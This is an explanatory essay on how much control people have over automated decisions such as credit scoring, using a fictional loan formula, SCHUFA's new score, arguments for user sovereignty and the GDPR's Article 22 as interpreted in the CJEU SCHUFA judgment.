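# User sovereignty and automated decisions: how much control people have over the systems that decide about them

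## How an automated decision is made and where a person can act on it

An automated decision is an outcome for a person that a computer system produces, or largely determines, from data about that person. Banks grant and refuse loans this way, welfare offices calculate payments, employers rank job applicants, and online platforms order the posts in a news feed. User sovereignty is the idea that people should have effective authority over how such systems treat them. How much authority they have in practice is hard to say in general, because a decision usually involves several steps run by different organisations, and a person may be able to do a good deal at one step and nothing at the next.

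### The steps from data to outcome

Take a bank that decides on loans with a formula:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1 × years in current job

Income and debt are in units of 10,000 euros, and the bank approves a loan if the score is at least 8. An applicant has an income of 40,000 euros, a debt of 15,000 euros and two years in the job. The score is 2 × 4 − 3 × 1.5 + 1 × 2 = 5.5, so the bank refuses the loan.

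The bank is fictional, but lenders have long used scorecards like this one. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, describes the method in *Scoring and Modeling*, a March 2007 chapter of its examiners' manual. The lender gives points for items such as income, length of employment and time at the current address, and adds them up.

Before scoring an applicant, the bank collects data from the applicant and from other companies. In Germany a bank may ask SCHUFA, a credit agency that by its own count stores data on about 68 million people. SCHUFA holds names, current and past addresses, details of accounts and loans, and unpaid claims, along with data from public debtor registers and data suppliers. Errors and gaps can enter at this step without the person having done anything. For example, the FDIC reports that some banks did not give credit bureaus their credit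 card customers' limits. A scoring model might then use a borrower's highest past balance in place of the missing limit, which would lower their score by making them seem to use more of their available credit than they did.

A model, meaning a formula or program, then turns the data about a person into a number called a score. SCHUFA introduced a new score on 17 March 2026, according to the bank BBVA's customer guide *The new SCHUFA score*. The new score ranges from 100 to 999 points, and SCHUFA calculates it by adding up the points for twelve criteria. The law firm PwC Legal notes that the old method used roughly 250 data points, and that a person now starts with 264 points for having no payment defaults.

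Somebody has to set a threshold, the value at which the outcome changes, before a score can be used to make a decision. In the loan example, the threshold is 8. The FDIC explains that each bank chooses cut-offs to suit how much risk it will accept, so a lender with a cut-off of 5 would have approved the same applicant. Some card issuers use two scores with a cut-off for each. An applicant who passes one and fails the other is in what the manual calls a gray area. The bank's managers decide which combinations of scores to accept in this area by looking at past losses for each combination.

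Software may then send the refusal automatically, or an employee may see the score first and confirm the refusal. Lenders also use scores to set credit limits and interest rates, so a person can be approved on worse terms without noticing that a system decided anything. Decisions in a news feed are even harder to notice, because users aren't notified when a post drops out of sight.

Finally, the decision becomes data for later decisions. When someone applies for a credit card or a current account, the bank's inquiry goes into SCHUFA's file and counts for twelve months. SCHUFA gives 117 points to a person with no such inquiries or new contracts, 82 to a person with one, 44 to a person with two, and none to anyone with three or more. Several inquiries within 28 days count as one, which protects people who compare offers within that period. But someone who is refused a card in January and tries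 other banks in March and May can lose all 117 points without having missed a payment. SCHUFA treats inquiries from shops, phone companies and insurers similarly, giving 99 points for none or one and zero for four or more. The company's reason is that people with many inquiries default more often.

Lenders that build models from their own past loans reuse outcomes in another way, but they only know how the borrowers they accepted repaid. They never find out how the applicants they refused would have repaid, so a mistaken refusal leaves nothing in their records that could correct the model. *Decision Provenance* (2018) proposes that organisations build systems to record the whole pipeline, from the inputs through the decisions to their flow-on effects. It argues that looking only at the algorithm misses much of what happens to people, but it does not measure how many organisations keep such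 records.

### Who can change what

The word "user" covers two groups of people. A direct user operates a system or has it act for them, like the reader of a news feed or a traveller who tells an AI agent to book a flight. (An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools toward a goal set by a user.) A decision subject is a person the system decides about, such as the loan applicant, whether or not they chose to deal with it. A ride-hailing driver is both, because the driver operates the app and the company may use data from it to close the driver's account.

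The deployer is the company or authority that uses the system to make decisions, and the supplier builds the model. One firm can be both. According to the FDIC, a bank may buy its model from a scoring company or have its own staff write it.

| Role | Who it is | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision subject | The loan applicant | Their own circumstances; where they apply; errors in their file, if the company that holds the file agrees |
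| Direct user | The reader of a news feed | The settings that the deployer offers; whether to go on using the service |
| Deployer | The bank | The threshold; which score to use; the outcome in a single case |
| Supplier | The company that built the model | Which data count, and how much |

SCHUFA sets the weights in its credit scores, but it does not decide whether a sale or a loan goes through. It says it has cut the weight of inquiries from 40 percent in the current bank score to around 20 percent in the new one, a change that neither consumers nor the banks that buy the score could have made. SCHUFA also writes that, among shops, phone companies and other firms outside banking, "each company decides for itself" whether to check a customer's credit and whether to conclude the contract. People who complain to the bank about the weights, or to SCHUFA about a refusal, are therefore complaining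 to the wrong organisation.

The deployer also chooses which score applies. SCHUFA says that individuals and companies both see its new score, and that it introduced the score partly because people want "data sovereignty". But when SCHUFA last gave a figure in 2026, only around 25 percent of the companies that used its older industry scores had switched, and the rest have until the end of 2028. A person may therefore study the published points for the new score and then deal with a bank that still uses an older one, which is not directly comparable.

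With AI systems the chain of suppliers can be longer. One company trains a model, another builds it into a product, and a third adjusts the product before the deployer buys it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the deployer, which the law holds responsible, may not know the risks of what it uses. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons, a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when the parts are combined. A bank cannot give a decision subject an explanation that it never received. This account is more an argument than a finding, though. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also describes responsibility as spread over many actors, and adds that researchers have documented little about which organisations depend on which.

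The FDIC tells its examiners to expect a bank's management to understand its scoring models thoroughly and test them regularly, including models the bank has purchased. The European Union's AI Act also assigns duties by role. According to *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), the act defines six categories of actors, including the provider (called the supplier above) and the deployer. Decision subjects are not one of the six, but the act lists them separately, as "affected persons", among those to whom it applies. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces this list.

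### Why a learned model is harder to question than a written rule

It matters how the loan formula was made. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, distinguishes three forms of automation. An organisation can create software that applies rules officials have already written, as benefits agencies do. It can have a computer imitate past human judgments, such as the marks teachers gave to essays. Or it can have a computer search past records for whatever predicts an outcome, such as repayment, and use the result as the rule. The last two rely on machine learning, in which the computer derives its rule from examples.

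Suppose the applicant asks why each 10,000 euros of debt lowers the score by three points. If a credit committee wrote the formula, somebody chose that number for a reason, and the applicant can argue that the reason is bad. If a computer learned the formula from past loans, the number is the value that best fitted the repayment records. No official chose it, so officials can defend it only by pointing to the fit. People made their choices earlier, when they picked the outcome to predict and the records to learn from. An applicant who wants to dispute the number has to dispute those choices, and will seldom know what they were.

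The number of inputs adds to the difficulty. A person can check a formula with three terms by hand, but not one with hundreds. In some models, debt doesn't even have a fixed weight, because its effect depends on everything else in the file. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave writes in *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights* that the logic can be impossible even for experts to interpret. He adds that it moves away from its original form as the system is retrained on feedback. An applicant who gets an accurate explanation in March may therefore face different weights in June.

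Bygrave himself warns against overstating this. Many automated systems, including much of the software that calculates welfare benefits, use no machine learning because they apply fixed statutory conditions. Among learned models, a simple decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) is far easier to explain than a neural network, which passes data through many layers of weighted connections. People were also making opaque decisions long before computers did. Bygrave's examples are American credit scoring before the 1970s and cronyism in the allocation of French childcare places.

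Even when every line of a written rule is open to inspection, the system doesn't account for facts that have no field. The textbook chapter describes a state system that assessed whether ill people qualified for a caregiver. One field was for foot problems, and the assessor entered that a certain person had none because the person was an amputee. Similarly, a loan applicant can tell a loan officer about an error in their credit file, but an online form may have no place to report it.

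Learned models may also make the reasons behind a policy clearer. The chapter cites work by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on housing assistance in the United States. Housing authorities that wrote their rules by deliberation ranked veterans above households especially burdened by rent, and seldom made clear why. Had they used machine learning, they would have had to name the outcome they wanted. This seems right, but it helps public debate about a policy more than it helps a person who has been refused.

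SCHUFA's new score falls somewhere between the two. It rests on statistics about past defaults, but anyone can read the points and add them up. So a good part of the opacity comes from secrecy and size, both of which a supplier can remove if it wants to. Publishing the points still doesn't supply the missing reasons. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), quotes one consumer's complaint: "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" This person can see from a points table how many points they lose for a recent move, but the only answer to their question is that a correlation exists.

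### Where a person can step in

Before the decision, people can choose what to disclose and where to apply, and they can check their file and ask for corrections. In some cases the law also lets them refuse a purely automated decision. Errors are easiest to fix at this stage, but people often do not know that a decision is coming or which file it will draw on.

During the decision, a person may have only seconds between pressing a button and reading the outcome. They can act in that time only if the deployer has built in a stop, such as a box for further information or an employee who reviews borderline cases and has the authority to override the score. The loan example has no stop, and the formula's three inputs do not include the applicant's signed contract for a better-paid job.

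After the decision, a person can ask for the reasons, demand that someone reconsider, complain to a regulator, or change something about their situation and apply again. People have more options at this stage than at any other, but they come late. If a bank reverses its refusal of a loan a month later, for example, the flat the applicant wanted to buy may already have been sold.

All of these openings can exist on paper and be of little use. Arvind Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that to assess the harm a decision system does, one has to look at the organisation that deploys it, since an algorithm's statistical properties reveal little about how people fare. The same holds for control. Practical control is what a user can in fact do, and it has five parts:

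1. The user knows that a decision has taken place.
2. They can learn the reasons for it.
3. They can reach someone who is able to change it.
4. They can get it changed in time and at a bearable cost.
5. They can refuse the decision or leave the system.

Strength in one part does not make up for the lack of another. An applicant who receives the full loan formula but can reach only a call centre with no authority over loans understands the refusal but cannot get it changed. A quick and generous appeal does not help a person who never hears of the decision.

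Complaints that vzbv collected between March and May 2026 show that consumers who knew their scores could still have trouble getting them explained or changed, even when the supplier published its criteria. These are striking cases from advice centres, and the federation warns that they can't be used to judge how common such problems are. Some consumers had seen a rating fall although neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed, and one who asked specific questions about the calculation got a general explanation. Another wrote to SCHUFA in early April to ask for information and a correction, and had received no reply by early May. A third asked for a review, and SCHUFA replied that the score was correct and that no change was possible. One person could correct the age of their address only by sending in an official certificate of residence, which they would have to pay for.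 Companies in Germany regularly check people's credit when they open a current account or sign a mobile phone contract, and some consumers told the advice centres that they felt forced to weigh every change of provider against its possible effect on their score.

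## What it means for users to be sovereign

The five parts of practical control describe what people can do about an automated decision, while user sovereignty is a claim about what they ought to be able to do. It implies, for example, that a bank has to answer an applicant who challenges a loan refusal, even if it would prefer not to. It doesn't imply that the applicant should get the loan.

Writers in this area use the word "sovereignty" loosely. In *Data sovereignty*, Hummel, Braun and colleagues (2021) reviewed work on that related term and found that its meaning varied considerably and that authors sometimes did not make clear what they meant by it. Those said to hold data sovereignty ranged from individuals to countries.

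### Sovereignty and its neighbours

The word "sovereignty" comes mainly from religion and politics. According to the German Ethics Council's *Big Data and Health* (2017), it once described a property of God or of an absolutist ruler, who could do or allow anything without regard for other powers. In international law, it now supports a state's authority to act on its own within its borders.

The legal scholar Teresa Scassa (2023), in *Sovereignty and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, separates the digital sovereignty of states from that of individuals. She uses Anupam Chander and Haochen Sun's definition of state digital sovereignty as the application of traditional state sovereignty to the online world. Governments typically assert it against companies. For example, a law could make banks keep customer data on servers inside the country, but it would give a loan applicant no more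 control over the bank's decision. State sovereignty can also harm users. Chander and Sun call it "both necessary and dangerous" and warn that it can give governments more powerful surveillance tools than any in history.

Consumer sovereignty is an economists' term for the power buyers have over producers because they can choose what to buy and from whom. This power does little for many people subject to automated decisions. SCHUFA sells its credit scores to banks and other companies, so a person with a bad score can leave the bank but can't take their business away from SCHUFA. A welfare claimant can't switch to another welfare office.

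Personal autonomy is a wider idea than user sovereignty. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2021) describes it as self-rule, the ability to form one's own view of what matters and to make the important decisions in one's life accordingly. The paper counts five things as parts of autonomy: a person's capacities, the duties of others to respect them, the respect others actually show, self-respect, and the exercise of the capacities. People also need material, legal and informational resources, and user sovereignty fits best among these. A person with no authority over a lender's model can still run their own life well in most respects, although some of their plans will be harder to carry out.

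Informational self-determination comes from German constitutional law. A 1983 census act required people to give their names, addresses, religious affiliation, and details of their education, occupation and housing. In its *Decision on the constitutionality of the 1983 Census Act* (1983), the Federal Constitutional Court held that individuals have the authority, in principle, to decide for themselves whether to disclose their personal data and how it may be used. Only an overriding public interest can justify limits on this authority. The court let the state collect the census data but required further procedural safeguards. It objected to some of the rules for sharing the data, including one that allowed census answers to be compared with the civil register.

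This right concerns data, whereas user sovereignty also concerns what an organisation does to someone based on that data. An applicant may have agreed to every use of their data and still receive a refusal that nobody will explain or reconsider.

### Understanding a system and having a say over it

Bygrave uses "cognitive sovereignty" to mean people's ability and entitlement to understand their surroundings and their place in them reasonably well, especially where this affects their choices. He takes the term from the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who wrote in 1986 that modern people were losing it because they increasingly depended on outside experts to tell them what is dangerous. Shoppers can't taste pesticide residue, for example, so they have to trust a laboratory.

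Beck seems to have thought that people are sovereign in this sense only if they can rely mainly on their own experience and reasoning. Bygrave considers that standard impossibly high. He thinks it's enough for a person to be able to get reliable knowledge and use it, which often means having someone to ask. A loan applicant doesn't need to be able to read the bank's model if a consumer adviser can read it and explain what it did. Bygrave also treats cognitive sovereignty as a matter of degree and says groups can have an interest in it. The residents of a district might want to know whether their postcode lowers everybody's score, which none of them could find out from a single refusal.

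Cognitive sovereignty is narrower than user sovereignty because it covers only understanding. It also differs from cognitive liberty, which is legal scholars' term for a person's freedom to govern their own thinking. That freedom becomes important when AI agents influence users' judgment.

Scassa's account is more about power. She borrows from the political scientist Peter Russell, who treats sovereignty as a claim that one party makes in its relationship with others. The claim has to be effective, meaning that the claimant can establish and maintain it, and legitimate, meaning that it has some moral basis. Russell was writing about states and Indigenous peoples, but the test applies quite well to individuals. For example, a right to an explanation may be legitimate, but it isn't effective if no bank honours it.

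For individual sovereignty, Scassa cites the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who speaks of self-ownership over one's body, choices and data. She finds elements of it in newer data protection laws, which let people move their data to another provider or have it erased. She thinks the rights to get an explanation, challenge a decision and have a human review it give people some ability to act when a system decides about them, though she does not see these rights as being about individual sovereignty as such.

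Control over data also has practical limits. Scassa notes that organisations may find it hard to erase a person's data because systems store it in complex ways, and that data protection laws tend not to cover anonymised data. A lender can also judge someone's creditworthiness by traits they share with a group instead of by their own credit history. So even if people withdrew every record about themselves, a model built on other people's records would still score them on their age or address.

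### Three arguments for user sovereignty

The argument from dignity has four steps:

1. People can weigh reasons and lead their lives by them.
2. Respecting such a being includes giving them reasons for what one does to them, and listening to their answer.
3. An organisation that decides something important about a person, and leaves them unable to understand or answer, handles them as an object.
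4. Whoever runs such a system therefore owes that person an explanation and a chance to respond.

Bygrave defends the part of this argument about understanding. He argues that people know who they are partly by knowing the world and their place in it, so keeping them uninformed about decisions affects their sense of self. He also cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who writes that someone who learns the reasons for what happens to them senses that others are treating them with respect.

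The third step is doubtful, because a lottery gives no reasons and insults nobody. Laitinen and Sahlgren would reply that much depends on what is at stake. They borrow an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who says that restricting religious practice is a serious matter, while having to stop at a red light hardly affects a person's autonomy. The dignity argument therefore has some force when a bank refuses a mortgage, but very little when a news feed ranks posts. Laitinen and Sahlgren also hold that an AI system can't literally respect or disrespect anyone because it is not a moral agent, so the duty to respect people falls on its designers and users.

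One argument for user sovereignty is that people can help correct mistakes in decisions about them, and this argument doesn't depend on a theory of dignity. Every decision system makes some mistakes, the person concerned often has the information that would reveal them, and the organisation may never find them on its own. Suppose a bank decides 10,000 loan applications and gets 97 percent of them right. The overall figure doesn't show which 300 decisions were wrong, but applicants can help identify them because they know whether the debt in the file is really theirs. Their help matters most with mistaken refusals, which don't appear in the lender's repayment records.

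As an example of what happens without such correction, Bygrave cites "robo-debt", Australia's automated recovery of supposed welfare debts, in which people had to go to great lengths to prove their innocence even when there was solid evidence of error. But he also points out that the people such welfare systems target are usually among those least able to stand up for their rights. This is a problem for the argument from error, which supports giving individuals a say only as far as doing so finds errors. If the worst-affected people seldom complain, an organisation might correct more mistakes by auditing a random sample of its decisions than by waiting for objections.

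The third argument concerns power, and it applies even to a system that makes no mistakes:

1. A person is unfree if somebody else can interfere in their affairs at will, even if that other party happens to leave them alone.
2. A deployer has this kind of power over people if nobody can question or reverse its decisions.
3. Good behaviour doesn't remove the power, because the deployer can change its behaviour tomorrow.
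4. To remove it, someone has to be able to check the deployer.

Republican political philosophers such as Philip Pettit call this kind of exposure domination, and their standard example is a slave with a kind master. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar situation in digital markets, in which a small number of organisations can observe, classify and act on people at scale, while those people can see little of how this happens and have few ways to contest it. It is a position paper and doesn't measure this imbalance.

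A critic can accept all four steps and still deny that the individual needs a say. If a regulator inspects the bank every month and can reverse its decisions, the bank's power is checked without the applicant having to do anything. A defender might answer that the applicant now depends on the regulator, which may be short of staff or uninterested in a single loan. This seems right, but it only shows that people need some way to trigger a review, which could equally be a complaint to the regulator, a complaint to a consumer association or an appeal to the bank.

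### What international principles ask for

In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Under it, organisations should tell people when an AI system has made or informed a decision about them. People should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and to put their case to a designated staff member who can review and correct it. These provisions come close to the first three parts of practical control.

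The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They call for giving people harmed by a system's output the information they need to challenge it. They also call for a plain account of the data and logic behind the output, but only "where feasible and useful". A bank with a very complicated model could try to use that exception to avoid explaining its decisions. The principles are less specific than UNESCO's text about who has to hear the challenge.

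Neither document binds a bank, so an applicant can quote them in a letter but can't sue a bank for ignoring them. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which the government set up in 2018, thought that principles of this kind could not replace regulation, as DataEthics.eu's *German Commission* reports. The commission also thought that not everything of ethical importance belongs in legislation.

### Does the word promise too much?

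A sovereign state has no authority above it. A loan applicant isn't in that position, because the lender decides what to do with its own money, and the applicant has no more authority over that choice than over a neighbour's decision to lend a car. "User sovereignty" can therefore seem too grand a name for a modest set of complaint rights.

One reply is that sovereignty has never justified every demand. Hummel, Braun and colleagues argue in *Sovereignty and Data Sharing* (2018) that a claim to sovereignty is legitimate only if it can be defended in dialogue with the people it is addressed to, and that it becomes despotism when it rests on whim or unreasonable self-interest. In the bank's case, the applicant may claim authority over the procedure and insist on correct data, reasons and a second look, but the bank may still refuse a bad risk.

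Bygrave admits that his term may strike people as cumbersome and pretentious, but he defends it partly on tactical grounds. Companies oppose disclosure by invoking weighty terms such as trade secrets and intellectual property, and a weighty term may help the other side too. This is reasonable advice for a campaign, but the term works less well as a description, because people who believe they're sovereign over a decision will be disappointed to learn that they can only ask for a review.

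In *How to Put the Data Subject's Sovereignty into Practice*, the theologian Peter Dabrock proposes a less demanding standard. He interprets data sovereignty as controllability over the use of one's data for as long as organisations process them, and explicitly contrasts this with control. With a direct debit, for example, customers don't approve each payment, but they can see it on their statement and cancel the arrangement. Hummel and colleagues, including Dabrock, want people to be able to protect, share and retract information in much the same way. They include sharing because some patients want researchers to have their data, and privacy rules alone don't help them provide it.

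Controllability is a better word than sovereignty for what a loan applicant can hope for. But the proposal is about data, and withdrawing data after a refusal doesn't reverse the refusal, so controllability has to cover the decision as well. It also has to mean control that users can exercise in practice. Otherwise a deployer could call its system controllable because there is a switch somewhere in a menu, even if users can't find the switch or it does nothing.

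### Does individual control burden the weaker party?

Every new right gives people more work, such as reading notices, checking files, writing letters and remembering deadlines, while a bank has a department for these tasks. Hummel and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal. They argue that ordinary users can't be expected to track everywhere their data go, and that if the law makes users sovereign over the data, a company may hold them partly responsible when something goes wrong.

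Keeping control of their data can also cost people money. The German Ethics Council discusses health insurers that reward customers for sharing data about how they live. Customers who decline may pay more, however healthy they are.

Hummel and colleagues reply that although an individual exercises sovereignty, other parties have to make it possible. Schools can teach people how data systems work, and companies can publish an algorithm's purpose, which most people will understand better than its code. They also suggest "data agents", programs or trustees that apply a person's standing instructions so the person doesn't have to decide on every request. The German Ethics Council assigns the main duty to the organisations that collect and process the data, and says the less those organisations do, the more reason the state has to step in. Alvarez-Pallete and colleagues go further and want to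 prohibit some uses of data even when a person has nominally consented, because individuals can't realistically judge or negotiate what happens to their data later.

These replies answer the objection only by changing the idea of sovereignty. The objection would succeed if sovereignty meant managing everything oneself. Under the revised idea, people exercise their authority largely through others and keep a few decisions for themselves. A prohibition even takes a choice away from them, so anyone defending it has to argue that the choice was worth little to begin with. Data agents add another problem, because users must be able to control the agent.

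### What if people prefer an accurate machine?

Suppose one bank uses software that gets 2 in 100 loan applications wrong, and the bank allows no appeal. Another bank's loan officers get 6 in 100 wrong, and appeals correct half of these, leaving 3. An applicant who only wants the correct result should go to the first bank. Bygrave accepts that automation can make decisions faster, more consistent and more accurate, and that the people being decided about may share in these gains. He also quotes the legal scholar Malcolm Langford, who thinks the aim should be to minimise danger whether it comes from a machine or a human.

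The first bank in the example doesn't have to choose between accuracy and appeals. If it added an appeal that corrected half of its mistakes and introduced no new ones, only 1 decision in 100 would be wrong. Real appeals cost money and can turn right decisions into wrong ones, so the gain isn't guaranteed, but accuracy is seldom a reason to offer no appeal.

The applicant also has to take the figure of 2 in 100 on trust. Bygrave notes that the promised benefits of automated decisions often fall short in practice, especially in government services. Even a correct figure only measures how well the model predicts what the bank chose to predict. A model may predict missed payments very well and still penalise the applicant for a history of illness, which they might think unfair however accurate the model is.

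Some people will know all this and still prefer to let the machine decide, and the idea of sovereignty doesn't forbid that. Laitinen and Sahlgren say that people can autonomously consent to guidance by others, and the German Ethics Council says that people can, in certain contexts, delegate their right to self-determination. But an applicant who waives an appeal does so only for themselves. Their preference is a reason to let people skip the appeal, but it doesn't entitle the bank to abolish it for other applicants.

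### The contented applicant

A woman asks a bank for 10,000 euros. Software approves the loan, and she has the money within a minute, at an interest rate she considers fair. She is happy with the loan and doesn't know that if the software had refused her, the bank would have given no reasons and nobody would have reconsidered the decision.

She has no complaint under the argument from error if the rate really is fair, but she may have no way to tell whether it is. She would be just as content if an outdated address in her file had added half a percentage point to the rate.

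The dignity argument is harder to apply. Laitinen and Sahlgren hold that people deserve respect because they have the capacity to govern their own lives, whether or not they use it. They argue that if only people who lead autonomous lives had a right to respect, someone whose upbringing had prevented her from becoming autonomous would have no grounds for complaint. They add that people can come to believe others who tell them they are incapable. A person may therefore be content only because she has stopped expecting a say. But it would be condescending to assume this about every satisfied customer, and most people who get a loan quickly are simply pleased to have it.

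On the argument from power, the borrower clearly lacks control over the decision, even though her loan was approved. The bank could have raised its threshold that morning, and she could have done nothing about it. A critic will say that this did her no harm, and that she would rather have a slightly cheaper loan than pay towards an appeals department she'll never use. That preference would deserve weight if she still held it after the bank told her everything, but she hasn't made that choice because she doesn't know there was one to make. She lost nothing on this loan, but she has no protection if the same software refuses her next year, and the bank can't use her satisfaction as evidence that refused applicants need no protection.

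## Which automated decisions the law lets people refuse

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, is the closest the law comes to letting people refuse an automated decision. It gives them a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a computer makes alone. The right covers only decisions that meet three conditions, and three exceptions permit many of these decisions.

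### A rule from 1978

The rule goes back to the French data protection act of January 1978, which barred courts from basing a judgment about someone's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. Public authorities and private companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole ground for a decision. The act also gave people the right to learn and dispute the reasoning behind automated processing whose results were used against them.

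The rule has since remained limited to decisions that are solely automated. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 required all member states to give people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluates them, for example their creditworthiness or performance at work. It made exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a law authorises. The GDPR, which has applied directly in every member state since May 2018, kept the rule and added an exception for people who explicitly consent. It also added a right to ask for human intervention after the decision.

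### When Article 22 applies

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out three conditions, all of which a case must meet. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

The GDPR does not define "decision", but the EU's Court of Justice reads the word broadly enough that even calculating a person's creditworthiness can count. The Court relied on recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, which gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

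The word "solely" is harder to interpret. In their 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities took the view that a company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee routinely apply the software's recommendations. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. If the employee does this, Article 22 gives no rights over the decision, not even reduced ones, however much the software influenced it.

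Legal effects are fairly easy to recognise. A welfare office that stops a benefit changes what the claimant is legally entitled to, and so does a company that cancels a contract. For "similarly significant" effects, the criteria in the guidelines are whether a decision substantially affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether the effect lasts, and whether it excludes or discriminates against the person. Refusing someone a job or a loan usually qualifies, but most targeted advertising doesn't, and the order of posts in a news feed would seldom qualify, though software makes far more decisions of that kind.

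The article's wording doesn't limit it to refusals, but it may not cover smaller disadvantages. On a loan of 10,000 euros, an extra half a percentage point of interest costs the borrower at most 50 euros a year, and it's hard to say whether a court would call this significant. The same half point on a mortgage could cost thousands of euros over the years.

### The exceptions, and what people get in return

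A deployer may make a solely automated decision with significant effects only if the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.

The dispute about the contract exception is over what "necessary" means. The 2018 guidelines interpret it strictly, so a company can't call automation necessary if a less intrusive method would achieve the same aim. In their example, automation might qualify when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and can't practically draw up a shortlist without software. A lender with a few dozen applications a day would find it harder to argue that automation is necessary.

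A law can authorise automated decisions, for example to monitor fraud and tax evasion (Recital 71), but it has to protect the people concerned. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, its safeguards must include suitable statistical methods, measures to correct inaccurate data and reduce errors, and protection against discrimination. They must also let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and challenge the decision.

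Companies that rely on a contract or on consent must also provide at least those last three rights. Public guidance can make them sound weaker. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a page from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, says the safeguards "may include" human intervention, but the regulation requires it when companies rely on a contract or consent.

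Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin. A deployer may base an automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and must have suitable safeguards in both cases. Recital 71 adds that automated decisions of this kind should not concern children, but a recital only guides how the articles are interpreted and isn't binding.

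Only the consent exception lets a person refuse outright, by withholding consent or withdrawing it later. An applicant whose bank validly relies on the contract exception can ask an employee to review the result, but Article 22 doesn't clearly entitle them to have a person decide from the start. If the bank relies on consent instead but turns away everyone who declines the automated check, applicants can refuse only by going without the loan, which makes it doubtful that those who agreed did so freely, as the GDPR requires.

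### A ban or a right to invoke

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 bans automated decisions or only lets people object to them. Suppose a bank uses software to decide 10,000 applications a year, and 50 applicants object. If the article only gives people a right to object, the bank can have an employee decide those 50 cases and leave the rest to the software. If it is a ban, the bank needs an exception before the software decides any of them.

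The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR supports the view that people have to invoke the protection against solely automated decisions. The article uses the word "right" and is in the chapter on individuals' rights, directly after the right to object. The EU's parallel directive on police data, adopted on the same day, requires member states to prohibit such decisions, so the legislators could have written an explicit ban into the GDPR if they had wanted one.

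The exceptions support reading the law as a ban on automated decisions rather than a right to object to them. One exception is for explicit consent, which a company would hardly need if it could automate until somebody objected. People also can't object to a decision they don't know about. The data protection authorities adopted this reading in their guidelines.

The Court of Justice agreed with them in *OQ v Land Hessen*, describing Article 22 as "a prohibition in principle" that can be breached even if the individual doesn't invoke it. The Court gave this point a single paragraph and didn't answer the arguments based on the article's wording, but its reading now governs how national courts apply the article. The deployer therefore has to find an exception or involve a person without waiting for anyone to object. Someone still has to discover a breach, however, and outsiders can't easily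 see how a bank made its decision.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

*OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment, began after a lender refused a woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

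She complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which found nothing unlawful, and then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give her the information that people can demand about automated decisions. The lender might have to give it to her but couldn't, because SCHUFA had never told the lender how it calculated the score.

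The Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automatically calculated score of how likely someone is to repay is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court accepted the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. It reasoned that if such a score counted only as preparation for a decision, companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

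It is unclear how much reliance counts as strong. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score is close to the facts of the case, but a phone company that refuses 60 of 100 after looking at other information may not be. The same score could therefore count as a decision when SCHUFA sells it to the bank but not when it sells it to the phone company. SCHUFA can't tell which applies from its own model, because the answer depends on how its customers use the score.

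When the ruling applies, SCHUFA needs one of the three exceptions. It has no loan contract with the people it scores, but the contract exception refers to "a data controller" (an organisation that decides how and why to process personal data), so the applicant's contract with the bank is arguably enough. The Wiesbaden court considered German law a more likely basis, but doubted that it was sufficient, because the relevant provision regulates the use of scores and not their calculation. The Court added that a national law can't authorise profiling that breaks the GDPR's general rules, or decide in advance how to balance the interests of companies and individuals. As the law firm Michalsons notes, the Court sent the case back to Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption applied.

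The woman complained in October 2018, but the Court did not rule until December 2023. By then, SCHUFA said it had erased the disputed score. The judgment may help other people get information from credit agencies, but it did not entitle her to a loan.

### The loan example with and without a clerk

The fictional bank's formula gives the applicant a score of 5.5, below the required 8. If the software sends the refusal by itself, all three conditions hold. The refusal is a decision, nobody took part in it, and the regulation lists the refusal of an online credit application as an example of a serious effect.

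The bank then needs an exception. It might argue that automation is necessary for the loan contract, but on a strict reading of "necessary", having branch staff who could make the decision counts against that argument. If the bank instead obtains the applicant's explicit consent, the applicant can later have an employee review the refusal and can point out that they have signed a contract for a better-paid job, but the employee may still refuse the loan.

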